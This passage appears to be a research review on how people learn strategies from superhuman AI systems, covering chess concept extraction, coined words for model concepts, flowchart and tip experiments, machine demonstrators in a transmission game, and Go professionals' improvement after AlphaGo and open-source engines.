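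The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero's choice in selected positions, which is a kind of fidelity and isn't the same as playing better. The experiment ended with the third phase, so it has no data on whether the players used the ideas in later games or remembered them a month later. Players also know that there is something to find in a puzzle, a hint they don't get in a game.

Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that their method finds only concepts that correspond to straight directions in the activations, and that it looks for a single concept behind each plan when there may be several. They add that weaker players might need a different kind of teaching. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would show why a tempting alternative fails.

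Later work on another chess network supports the idea that strong programs move away from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be detected in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Schut and colleagues had also searched late layers. However, accuracy may fall because a deep layer has begun turning an assessment into a choice of move, which wouldn't mean the layer contains a new idea for people to learn. The study tested what a network represents, so it doesn't show what the grandmasters learned.

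### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they were studying. Schut and colleagues note that any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Been Kim (2025), the last of whom also worked on the Schut paper, propose that people coin words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach to machines.

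One argument for giving machine concepts new names is that familiar labels mislead. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the machine's concept may differ from the human one.

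Hewitt and colleagues also respond to the objection that we already have all the words we need, since a long enough description can cover any concept. They agree that such a description may exist, but argue that it would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat".

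This is a good argument for naming concepts that people already grasp. "House" works because everyone who uses the word has seen houses. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and say that a new word succeeds only if the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows. Players would probably still need the puzzles to learn the chess concepts, and the word would mainly help them discuss what they had found.

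Another objection is that machine concepts will come to match ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues instead expect the gap to widen with superhuman systems, because people can't yet do what those systems do. Their view is similar to Olah's conjecture about increasingly alien concepts, and there is little direct evidence for either.

### Training a word into a model

A language model stores an embedding, a list of learned numbers, for every word or word fragment. Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding for one new word, typically starting from the embedding of an unrelated word, and freeze the rest of the model. They put the new word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding to make the first response more likely and the second less likely. The model behaves as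 before whenever the new word is absent.

Their first experiments used Gemma, a small model from Google. One new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. Adding the new word to the request made the model's guesses much more varied.

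The researchers used that word to teach the machine a human concept. To learn a concept from the machine, they had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scored answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma produced effusive, richly worded text. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The researchers learned only a little about Gemma's standards from this, because the two requests produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average, respectively, and it had a strong tendency to give everything a 4.

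Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly, with seven simple concepts such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

(score with the word − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

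Answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples of single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98 per cent of that gap, shortening answers to about two sentences. Across the seven concepts, the words closed an average of 92 per cent of their gaps. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36 per cent.

### Asking the model what the word means

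The researchers also asked the model to explain its new words, although its training had included no definitions. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test an explanation, they put it in the request in place of the new word and measured the effect. Longer explanations, which a second model compiled from the first model's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. The best single-word synonym for each concept closed only 39 per cent on average.

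Some synonyms worked for no reason a person could see. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, the model suggested "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking the ordinary Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4.

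These synonyms show a weakness in the check, at least for anyone who wants to learn from the explanations. An explanation passes if it makes a model behave in the right way, even if it makes no sense to people. The compiled explanation for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, so it worked better than the examples. But its instructions were to reply with random words or strings of characters, to misspell things and perhaps to refuse. A person who read them might never guess that the word meant incorrect answers.

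In most of these tests the researchers had chosen the meaning themselves, so they knew it in advance. One test came closer to a machine concept. It used a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state this definition but can't recognise such answers by reading them. When the researchers asked for such an answer, Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent of the time with five examples instead. However, the word for short answers produced probable ones 72 per cent of the time, so Gemma may partly have learned that shorter answers tend to be more probable. The researchers argue that it learned more than that, because when they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, it did better with the new word than with examples, and only 4 per cent of its answers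 were short.

These results all concern what models do with new words. The chess puzzles could be used to test whether a coined word would help a person learn. The grandmasters had to work out for themselves which puzzles shared an idea. If one group of players saw an invented name on every puzzle and another group saw the same puzzles without names, the difference in their final scores would measure how much the name helped.

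## Do people decide better when given the extracted rules?

Schut and colleagues showed grandmasters positions and moves but no rule, and their experiment had no control group. Other researchers have written out a machine's strategy as a rule, given it to randomly chosen people, and compared them with people who didn't get it. The rules usually helped, but some correct advice made people's decisions worse.

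### A climb with hidden rewards

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. The first step leads to one of three nodes. Each of these leads to one node above it, and each of those leads to two at the top, which makes twelve nodes and six paths. Every node hides a gain or a loss. Before the climb, the player can pay $1 in game money to uncover any node. The score is the sum of the values along the chosen path minus the fees, so a good player has to know which nodes to uncover and when to stop.

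The game has three versions, which differ in where the large values are. Within each cell of the table, all the values are equally likely.

| Version | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | ±2, ±4 | ±4, ±8 | ±24, ±48 |
| Early | ±24, ±48 | ±4, ±8 | ±2, ±4 |
| Even | ±5, ±10 | ±5, ±10 | ±5, ±10 |

The researchers designed their method, AI-Interpret, for policies found by reinforcement learning, but these trees were small enough for dynamic programming, which finds the best policy exactly by working backwards from the final decisions. The policy balances the value of the chosen path against the cost of looking, but players can't use it in its raw form.

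### From policy to flowchart

AI-Interpret starts with a record of 64 games the policy played and describes each click using 14,206 true-or-false statements, such as "this node is on the highest level among the unobserved ones". It then searches for a rule that combines these statements with "and" and "or" to accept the clicks the policy made and reject the ones it rated lower.

A rule that covers every click may be far too long, or impossible to express in the vocabulary, so AI-Interpret sorts the clicks into clusters of similar cases, about 20 for these games, and estimates how easily a rule could describe each cluster. It then searches for a single rule that covers all the clusters, joins no more than five statements with "and", and earns at least 70 per cent of the policy's reward. If it finds none, it drops the cluster that is hardest to describe and searches again. Among rules that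 earn about the same reward, it picks the one with the fewest statements.

The method therefore gives up some fidelity to get a short rule that still scores well. On average, the final rules were based on 59 per cent of the recorded clicks but earned 87 per cent of the policy's reward. Dropping awkward cases seems to have been essential, because AI-Interpret found a rule in all 120 trial runs, while the same rule-finding method without clusters found one in only 26.

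Skirzyński and colleagues then turned the rules into flowcharts by hand, and reworded the questions after pilot tests with participants. For the late version, the flowchart comes down to two questions about any hidden node:

1. Was the last value you uncovered a 48? If so, don't click this node.
2. If not, is this node on the highest level that still has hidden nodes? Click it if it is, and leave it alone if it isn't.

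When the chart allows no more clicks, the player takes the best path found so far. In practice, following the chart means uncovering top nodes until a 48 appears. The other two steps of a path can change the total by at most 12 points, so they hardly matter, and at least one of the six top nodes hides a 48 in 82 per cent of games. A player who follows the chart exactly earns 39.17 points per game on average, compared with 39.97 for the optimal policy.

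The chart for the early version is even simpler. The player uncovers the three first steps and takes the best. The best of three such values averages 31.5 points, and the fees total 3, so the player can expect 28.5 points, compared with 30.14 for the optimal policy.

The even version needs a more complicated chart. The player looks at the first two steps of the most promising path until they find a +10, then uncovers the two nodes above it. If the best path goes through the +10, they stop. Otherwise, they keep searching lower down. This strategy earns 7.03 points, compared with 9.33 for the optimal policy.

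### Four experiments with flowcharts

Skirzyński and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first three experiments, one for each version, they randomly assigned people to play ten test rounds with or without the flowchart.

The two measures were click agreement and a score. Click agreement is the share of a person's clicks that the chart allows, with a deduction for stopping too early. The score is the total of the uncovered values on the player's best path, minus the fees. It leaves out nodes that were still hidden, because their values average zero and would only add random variation.

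| Version | People analysed | Median agreement without and with the chart | Share above 80% agreement | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 157 | 46.6%, 74.1% | 9%, 48% | 33.25, 36.80 |
| Early | 146 | 44.7%, 65.7% | 8.57%, 36.84% | 22.85, 24.45 |
| Even | 119 | 33.5%, 54.0% | 0%, 25.42% | 4.00, 6.20 |

All of these differences in median agreement and score were statistically significant except the difference in score in the early version. In that version, the chart recommends looking at the nearest rewards first, which most people do anyway.

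The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers told the flowchart groups to follow the chart and paid them a bonus for doing so, while paying the control groups for their scores. The scores are more convincing, because people with a chart scored higher even though their bonus didn't depend on their scores.

The even version also took much more preparation. Both groups practised the chart's vocabulary at length, and sessions averaged 51 minutes, compared with about ten for the other two versions. The researchers excluded 30 of the 149 recruits for needing at least four attempts to pass a quiz. The result therefore applies to people who could learn the terms.

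The fourth experiment compared flowcharts with performance feedback among 440 people, across all three versions of the game. After each climb, people in the feedback groups learned whether their first step had been on the best path. If it hadn't, they had to wait, longer for worse mistakes. Median agreement was 49.8 per cent with flowcharts and 34.9 per cent with feedback, and the median scores were 20.10 and 14.25. The flowcharts' advantage was significant in the late and even versions but not in the early one. Because the overall medians combine versions with very different typical scores, the difference of nearly six points doesn't predict the gain in any one version.

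Feedback of this kind is also a fairly weak baseline. It concerned the path people took, but the skill lies in choosing which nodes to uncover. A player who had searched sensibly could still get a penalty because of an unlucky hidden node. Skirzyński and colleagues mention existing tutoring programs that give feedback on how people make their decisions, and these would be a harder test.

### One tip for a kitchen

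In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) looked for the single piece of advice that would most improve what people were already doing, rather than a flowchart that tells a player what to do at every point.

In the game, the player manages a kitchen that has to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps but takes 6 to plate one. The server takes 12 steps to cook and 1 to plate, and the sous-chef falls in between on most jobs. It is sometimes better to leave a worker idle until a suitable job comes up than to give them a job they do slowly.

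To choose a tip, the researchers first recorded people playing without advice. They also trained a network to play well and used it to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the same measure of an action's expected reward that VIPER uses. Their program then went through the games of the weakest quarter of players, changed each action that a candidate tip would have changed, and added up the improvement:

gain = Σ [*Q*(*s*, action under the tip) − *Q*(*s*, action taken)]

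Suppose a player had the chef plate a burger, which left the kitchen needing 12 more steps, when another action would have left only 9. A tip against plating would get 3 points of credit for that decision. The calculation assumes that following a tip doesn't change which situations the player meets later. That can't be exactly true, but Bastani and colleagues saw no large shifts in practice. They also dropped tips that rarely applied or often conflicted with the network. In pilot tests, participants couldn't apply combinations of tips, so each person got only one.

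The program chose the rule "Chef should never plate" when all three workers were present. In a second version of the game, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the program chose "Server should cook twice" for the remaining four rounds.

The researchers tested these tips on 2,328 new people, whom they paid according to speed. Some got no tip, and some got the program's tip. Others got the tip that experienced players had voted for most often, or one based simply on what the optimal policy did most frequently. The table gives the average number of steps in the final round, where fewer is better:

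| Advice | All three workers | After the chef leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.86 | 37.82 |
| Program's tip | 22.99 | 37.14 |
| Players' favourite | 24.06 | 37.62 |
| Most frequent optimal action | 24.04 | 38.37 |
| Best possible | 20 | 34 |

For the program's tip with all three workers, the paper's main text gives 22.5 steps instead of 22.99. Either way, the average saving is much smaller than the program's predictions of 2.43 steps with the chef and 2.32 without. Those predictions assumed that everyone would follow the tip.

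After the chef left, 19 per cent of people given the program's tip found a perfect schedule by the final round, compared with less than 1 per cent in every other group.

### Following advice that looks wrong

Many players at first rejected the tip "Server should cook twice" because the server cooks slowly and the rounds with the chef had taught them not to have the server cook. Over four rounds, the share who followed the tip more than doubled. One player wrote that they had tried it only after running into trouble, and "came out ahead".

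The players' favourite for the same situation was "Server should cook once". More people followed it and more liked it, although following it makes a perfect schedule impossible. People who received no tip had the server cook once about as often, so the tip mostly matched what players would have done anyway. Ranking the tips by how many people liked or accepted them would have put the wrong one first.

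People given the program's tip also adopted parts of the optimal schedule that nobody had told them about, such as having the server chop only once. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that participants learned more than the tip. Some of these changes may follow from the tip, since a server who cooks twice has less time to chop. But the tip leaves most of the schedule open, so the people who reached 34 steps must have worked out the rest.

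*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), the journal version of the study, points out that people can also follow a correct tip perfectly and still do worse, because they don't adjust their later decisions to fit it. The tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" correctly describes the optimal schedule when the chef is absent, but people who received it were slower than people who received no tip. Bastani and colleagues think it drew attention to the end of the game, when little time is left to save, and away from cooking, which is the bottleneck.

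### When learned rules do harm

Research on Michie's ultra-strong criterion has studied such harm directly. It mostly uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Given a list of parents and some examples of grandparents, it could find the rule "*X* is a grandparent of *Y* if *X* is a parent of someone who is a parent of *Y*". The output is already in symbols, so the experiments can focus on whether people learn from it.

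In the first of these experiments, by Muggleton and colleagues in 2018, people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples alone, but King reports that they could apply the definition the program had learned to new cases. This met Michie's criterion, at least for a simple classification task.

In Ai's 2020 study, some learned rules for simple games made people play worse. Its hypothesis was that a rule does harm when it is complex and mentally demanding to carry out.

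A short rule can still take a lot of work to apply. The rule "Make a move after which every reply leaves you a winning move" fits in one sentence, but on a board with six free squares a player may have to check 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences. Someone who loses track while doing this could easily do worse than someone playing by intuition. The packing program c14 has the same problem, because a person applying its three lines has to calculate a score for every bin. The flowchart for the late version of the monkey game avoids this problem because its questions are only about things the player can see on the screen.

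A teacher can also spread the effort over several lessons. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tested this with merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. People understood more when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity. The order may have helped because a learner who already knows how to merge has only one more idea to find. Some people rediscovered a divide-and-conquer strategy, and people who also saw machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

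People did much of the translating in these studies. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* notes that the explanations used to teach people a winning strategy for the Island Game were hand-crafted from the learned programs, and that the sorting lessons used templates. The same 2025 study tried using language models to explain a strategy for active learning, which means choosing what to ask or test next, but according to its title, these explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people. Newer models may do better, though fluent writing isn't enough. King warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached a conclusion.

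### Textbook instructions from a chess tablebase

Guid, Bratko and colleagues tried to automate part of the translation in chess. *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009) deals with the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king. The stronger side can nearly always win, in at most 33 moves, but has to drive the lone king into a corner of the bishop's colour.

According to the paper, extracting knowledge from tablebases is extremely difficult, whether by hand or by machine. Its approach combines a specialised search with argument-based machine learning, in which an expert explains some of the examples in the field's own terms and the program has to find rules consistent with those explanations. The rules are therefore likely to use ideas a chess player recognises, whereas a program working from the table alone might pick any pattern that fits.

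The team used this semi-automatic method to produce instructions for teaching the ending. *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames*, from a later project by Guid, Možina and colleagues, describes a program that records each student's progress and uses a search engine to check the student's moves and give feedback. It would also be a good setting for an experiment in which one group studied the instructions while another spent the same time practising against the tablebase, and both then had to deliver checkmate within 50 moves without help.

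### How much of the advantage people gained

The flowchart and kitchen studies both know the best possible result, so we can work out how much of the distance between unaided people and the machine the advice closed:

share closed = (average with advice − average without) / (best possible − average without)

| Task | Average without advice | Average with advice | Best possible | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
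| Monkey, late | 28.41 | 34.47 | 39.97 | 52% |
| Monkey, early | 22.75 | 24.02 | 30.14 | 17% |
| Monkey, even | 4.17 | 5.95 | 9.33 | 34% |
| Kitchen, all workers | 23.86 | 22.99 | 20 | 23% |
| Kitchen, no chef | 37.82 | 37.14 | 34 | 18% |

This table uses means because the optimal policy's score is also a mean. The early version's 17 per cent may be due to chance, since the difference in scores there wasn't significant.

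Advice narrowed the gap to the optimal policy most in the late version, where people's habits are poor and the fix is simple. Even there, people missed nearly half of the possible gain. Little of that shortfall comes from the chart itself, because a player who followed it exactly would fall only 0.8 points short of the optimal policy. People with the chart fell 5.5 points short on average, so most of the loss came from not following it.

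In the even version, people with the chart fell 3.4 points short of the optimal policy, and 2.3 of those came from the chart's simplifications. A more accurate chart would have been longer, and even with this one only a quarter of people reached 80 per cent agreement. Across AI-Interpret's trial runs, the rules averaged fewer than three questions, and in the kitchen people could use only one tip. A translation for untrained people apparently has to be about this short and must leave out whatever doesn't fit. Nunn's readers, who will study a book about a single chess ending, can presumably manage much more.

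### Did people understand the rules?

People can follow a chart correctly without knowing why it works, as with the XOR rule for Nim. So click agreement, which Skirzyński and colleagues treat as a measure of how well people understood the strategy, may show only that they could follow the chart.

Changing the fee would distinguish the two. Suppose the best value a player has found at the top in the late version is 24. Another top node has a one-in-four chance of containing a 48, which would add 24 points, so clicking it is worth about 6 points on average. The player should click if the fee is $1 but stop if it is $10. Someone who only followed the chart would click in both cases.

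The kitchen study contains something close to such a test. After three rounds with all the workers, the researchers asked players to pick the best tip for a kitchen whose chef had left. The most popular choice was that the server shouldn't cook, both among the first players, who had received no tips, and among the later groups. That tip was right for the kitchen they had played in, but without the chef the server has to cook two burgers. The players who chose it had learned the rule but not when it stops applying, although they might have noticed after a few rounds of the new game.

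It is also unclear whether the gains would last without the advice, because the flowcharts and tips stayed available in every test round. In the fourth flowchart experiment, click agreement rose over the ten rounds, but people may just have become quicker at reading the chart. Muggleton and colleagues did take the rule away before testing people, but they tested only what people remembered shortly after studying it.

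Skirzyński and colleagues suggest using their flowcharts to teach people as well as to support them during a decision. Removing the chart after five rounds, and paying everyone for their scores, would show whether people learn from it. The even version would be more informative, since almost anyone could remember to look for a 48 in the other version.

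## Can people learn a machine's method by watching it?

People learn many skills by watching someone else, without a written rule. If they can learn machine-discovered methods the same way, some of those methods may not need an explicit translation. Schut and colleagues' study of grandmasters suggests that people can, but it had no control group. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment on 1,155 people, in which some groups had no machine to watch.

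### A game that rewards early losses

Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. The links leading out of a node stayed hidden until the player reached it.

The nodes belonged to four levels, which the players couldn't see. On the lowest level, a player could go back and forth along links worth 200 and earn up to 2,000 points. The links worth 400 were only on the highest level, and reaching it took at least three links worth −50. Three of these losses followed by seven gains of 400 made 2,650 points, the highest possible score. But for the first six moves, a player on this route had fewer points than one collecting 200s, so the losses looked like a mistake for most of the game.

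The machine players were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Like people, they saw only the links leading out of the current node, but they got through 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people got through six. The machines first learned to collect immediate gains and only later learned to accept early losses that led to larger gains.

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the first-generation players were machines, and the other 15 contained only people. Everyone in the first generation practised alone and then solved four networks, with their solutions recorded.

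In later generations, each player first practised on two networks. The player then saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. For each of four networks, the player watched a replay, repeated the moves, tried the network alone and compared the results. Finally, the player solved four new networks, and the next generation could watch those solutions. No network came up again later for the same player, so memorising a route didn't help.

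### What lasted for five generations

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy to the end. This means that at least one person in every later generation averaged more than 2,000 points, which is impossible without accepting losses. In the other six, people learned the strategy from the machines but later generations lost it. The researchers' estimates of the average scores show how much the machines helped:

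| Generation | Human-only | Mixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,482 | 1,887 | 405 |
| Fifth | 1,586 | 1,815 | 229 |

Nobody in the fifth generation had watched a machine play, so the benefit outlasted the machines. But it shrank by 43 per cent in three generations, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether it would have disappeared. The mixed populations' average also stayed below 2,000, so many of their members can't have been using the strategy consistently.

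Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to describe their approach in writing, but didn't pass these descriptions on. In the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 per cent of people in each later generation wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, compared with fewer than 3 per cent before watching a demonstrator. The people who described this strategy had worked out the rule from moves alone. Many others kept to immediate gains, and one wrote that choosing the negative links "makes no sense, after all".

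The researchers had to adjust the game repeatedly before people could learn the strategy. In an early pilot, they gave players the strategy in writing, and only 4 of 10 could reproduce it. Making the text more prominent in a later pilot did not help significantly. Players also struggled when the best strategy required an exact number of large losses. In the final version, players only had to take a loss whenever one was available.

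The pilots were small and often changed several things at once, so they don't show whether people learn better from watching or from reading. A direct test would have been to give one group the written rule in the final game and another group the demonstrations.

### Three conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can permanently change how people solve problems if it meets three conditions. It must be hard for people to find on their own, or the machine contributes little. It must be easy enough to learn and pass on. It must also be visibly better than what people already do, so that they choose to copy it. The researchers give AlphaFold as an example of a discovery people haven't been able to learn, since its predictions have not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

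They explored these conditions with a simulation. Its agents could use a random strategy (600 points on average), a short-sighted one (1,400) or the best one (2,200). The researchers varied how likely an agent was to discover the best strategy and how reliably it copied a demonstrator. Machine agents were 1,000 times as likely as human agents to make the discovery.

When agents copied the highest scorer they could see, and copied reliably enough, the machines' discovery survived in cases where human agents would almost never have found it. The machines made almost no lasting difference when agents copied someone at random.

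People can keep a strategy that most of them fail to learn, provided they can tell who is doing well. Suppose only one of the eight players in a generation knows the strategy, and anyone who copies that player has a 40 per cent chance of learning it. Each player in the next generation sees five of the eight, so on average five of them will see the one who knows. If they all copy the highest scorer, two will learn the strategy on average, and the number who know it doubles. If they choose at random, only one on average will copy the right player, and the expected number of learners falls to 0.4.

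This makes the condition of visible success hard to meet outside games. A doctor who tries a machine's unusual treatment plan may not know for years whether it was better, and colleagues may have no score to compare.

The simulation assumes the rates of discovery and copying, so it can't predict whether people could learn a particular real method. The experiment also provides little evidence about complex methods, because its strategy fits in one sentence: take losses when they are available, then collect the largest gains. Four demonstrations are enough to suggest that rule, but they could hardly convey the thousands of overlapping heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in a language model's arithmetic.

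### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go is a much harder test. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, using moves that professionals found strange. In May 2017, AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, released 50 games that the program had played against itself. Players could study the moves but could only guess at the plans behind them.

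This changed after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out and other developers built study tools around such programs. For any position, these tools show several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how play would probably continue. Players can also enter their own move to see how much it lowers their estimated chance of winning and how the program would respond.

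Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these dates to compare the two ways of learning. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, Leela Zero chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after both:

gap = (chance after the program's move) − (chance after the player's move)

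If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell clearly after the open-source programs were released. The gap narrowed only in roughly the first 50 moves by each player.

To check whether the programs were responsible, Shin and colleagues used South Korea's compulsory military service. Players who were serving had little access to the tools, and as a group they showed no lasting improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that after the tools came out, the gap for players with access fell by 0.278 percentage points more than the gap for those without. If the opponent plays as before, that adds up to roughly 14 percentage points over 50 moves.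 Between AlphaGo's victory and the tools' release, the difference was only 0.076 points and wasn't statistically significant. Military service had no significant effect on the gap before AlphaGo, so service itself is less likely to explain the result.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the programs' reasoning but not from seeing the moves alone. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The estimated improvement in the earlier period is 0.076 points with a standard error of 0.133, so the data are also compatible with an improvement of about 0.3 points, as large as the later one. Professionals may also have needed more than a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

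Besides evaluating moves, Leela Zero could demonstrate good play in any position a player wanted to study, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them. Neither gave reasons in words. A player could see that a move rated at 52 per cent was worse than one rated at 55 per cent, but still had to work out why. With Leela Zero, the player could investigate by trying other moves and seeing how the program replied.

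### New moves and memorised openings

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, extended the analysis to more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They evaluated the moves with KataGo, a stronger open-source program. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

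Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The researchers compared each game's opening with all earlier games in their records and found the first move that made the sequence new. This move should come later as the records grow, because more sequences have already been played, but it suddenly came earlier after the programs arrived.

These new moves improved by 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for other moves. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs and about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

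The study's title attributes the improvement to novelty, but the direct contribution of new moves must be small. Each game has only one first new move, and an extra gain of 0.515 points on that move raises the average over the 60 opening moves studied by less than 0.01 points. New openings may have led to better play later, but the figures don't establish this, and the researchers leave the cause open.

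Memorisation could explain much of the pattern without any deeper learning. A professional who had learned a program's favourite openings by heart would play better and depart from old games sooner. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games had left all previous sequences. Those moves improved too.
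- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choices. These replies also got better.
- They added 600,000 moves by a program to the records, dated just before the programs appeared, so that copied openings would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together these results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation of smaller patterns. Go players study standard sequences for a single corner of the board, and a familiar corner can appear in a position that is new as a whole. Players can also use the tools to prepare replies to an opponent's likely mistakes. A memorised move might also differ from KataGo's choice because the player learned it from another program. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation, which seems right. In the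 earlier study, players didn't improve after their first 50 moves, which suggests that the programs taught openings, and perhaps some general principles for using them, more than they taught fighting in complicated positions.

Another group's paper, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, 2023), also reports that professionals improved, with larger gains among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI. Players of every level learned, but weaker ones benefited more. The study covers nearly 750,000 moves, according to *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025). The difference between countries supports the view that the programs caused the improvement, because a general change in professional Go would not obviously produce larger gains where players had more exposure to AI.

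### An attack learned from game records

In a clearer case, someone learned a machine's method for beating KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The network won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo's search examined ten million positions before each move, the network won 72 per cent of games.

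The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A person would normally see the danger much sooner.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help by studying the attacker's games. He ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to Vice. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He also beat a KataGo program that started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

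Pelrine could also adapt the method to a different opponent. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo and won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same idea, even when Leela Zero examined far more positions than it needs to outplay people. By this measure, he understood the method better than someone who had memorised a sequence of moves, and in one respect he could apply it more widely than the program that found it. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

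The attack was surely easier to learn because it uses tactics every Go player knows, such as surrounding a group and distracting the opponent elsewhere. Someone watching the 549-move checkmate from the chess tablebase has no familiar plan to recognise. Pelrine was also a skilled player who had helped analyse the attack for the paper, so his success doesn't show how many ordinary players could learn it from the game records alone.

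He also didn't need to know why KataGo makes this mistake. Wang and colleagues traced the difference between ring and non-ring positions to a few groups of values in one of KataGo's layers, but they don't have a full account of the error. A player can use the attack without this knowledge, though someone trying to repair KataGo would want it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, a retrained attacker could still beat it, using larger rings with different shapes inside them.

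### What the moves leave open

A demonstration shows which actions a machine took and how well they worked, but the watcher has to infer which features of the situation mattered and where the method fails.

Several rules can fit the same moves. Suppose a player watches someone take three losses and then seven gains of 400. The player could conclude that the strategy is to take a loss on the first three moves, as one participant in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment described it, or to keep taking losses until a better link appears, as another wrote. Both rules work if three losses lead to the highest level, but on a network that needs four, a player following the first rule would stop taking losses too early. A demonstrator could show the difference by including such a network, but only if someone knew that learners were likely to confuse the two rules.

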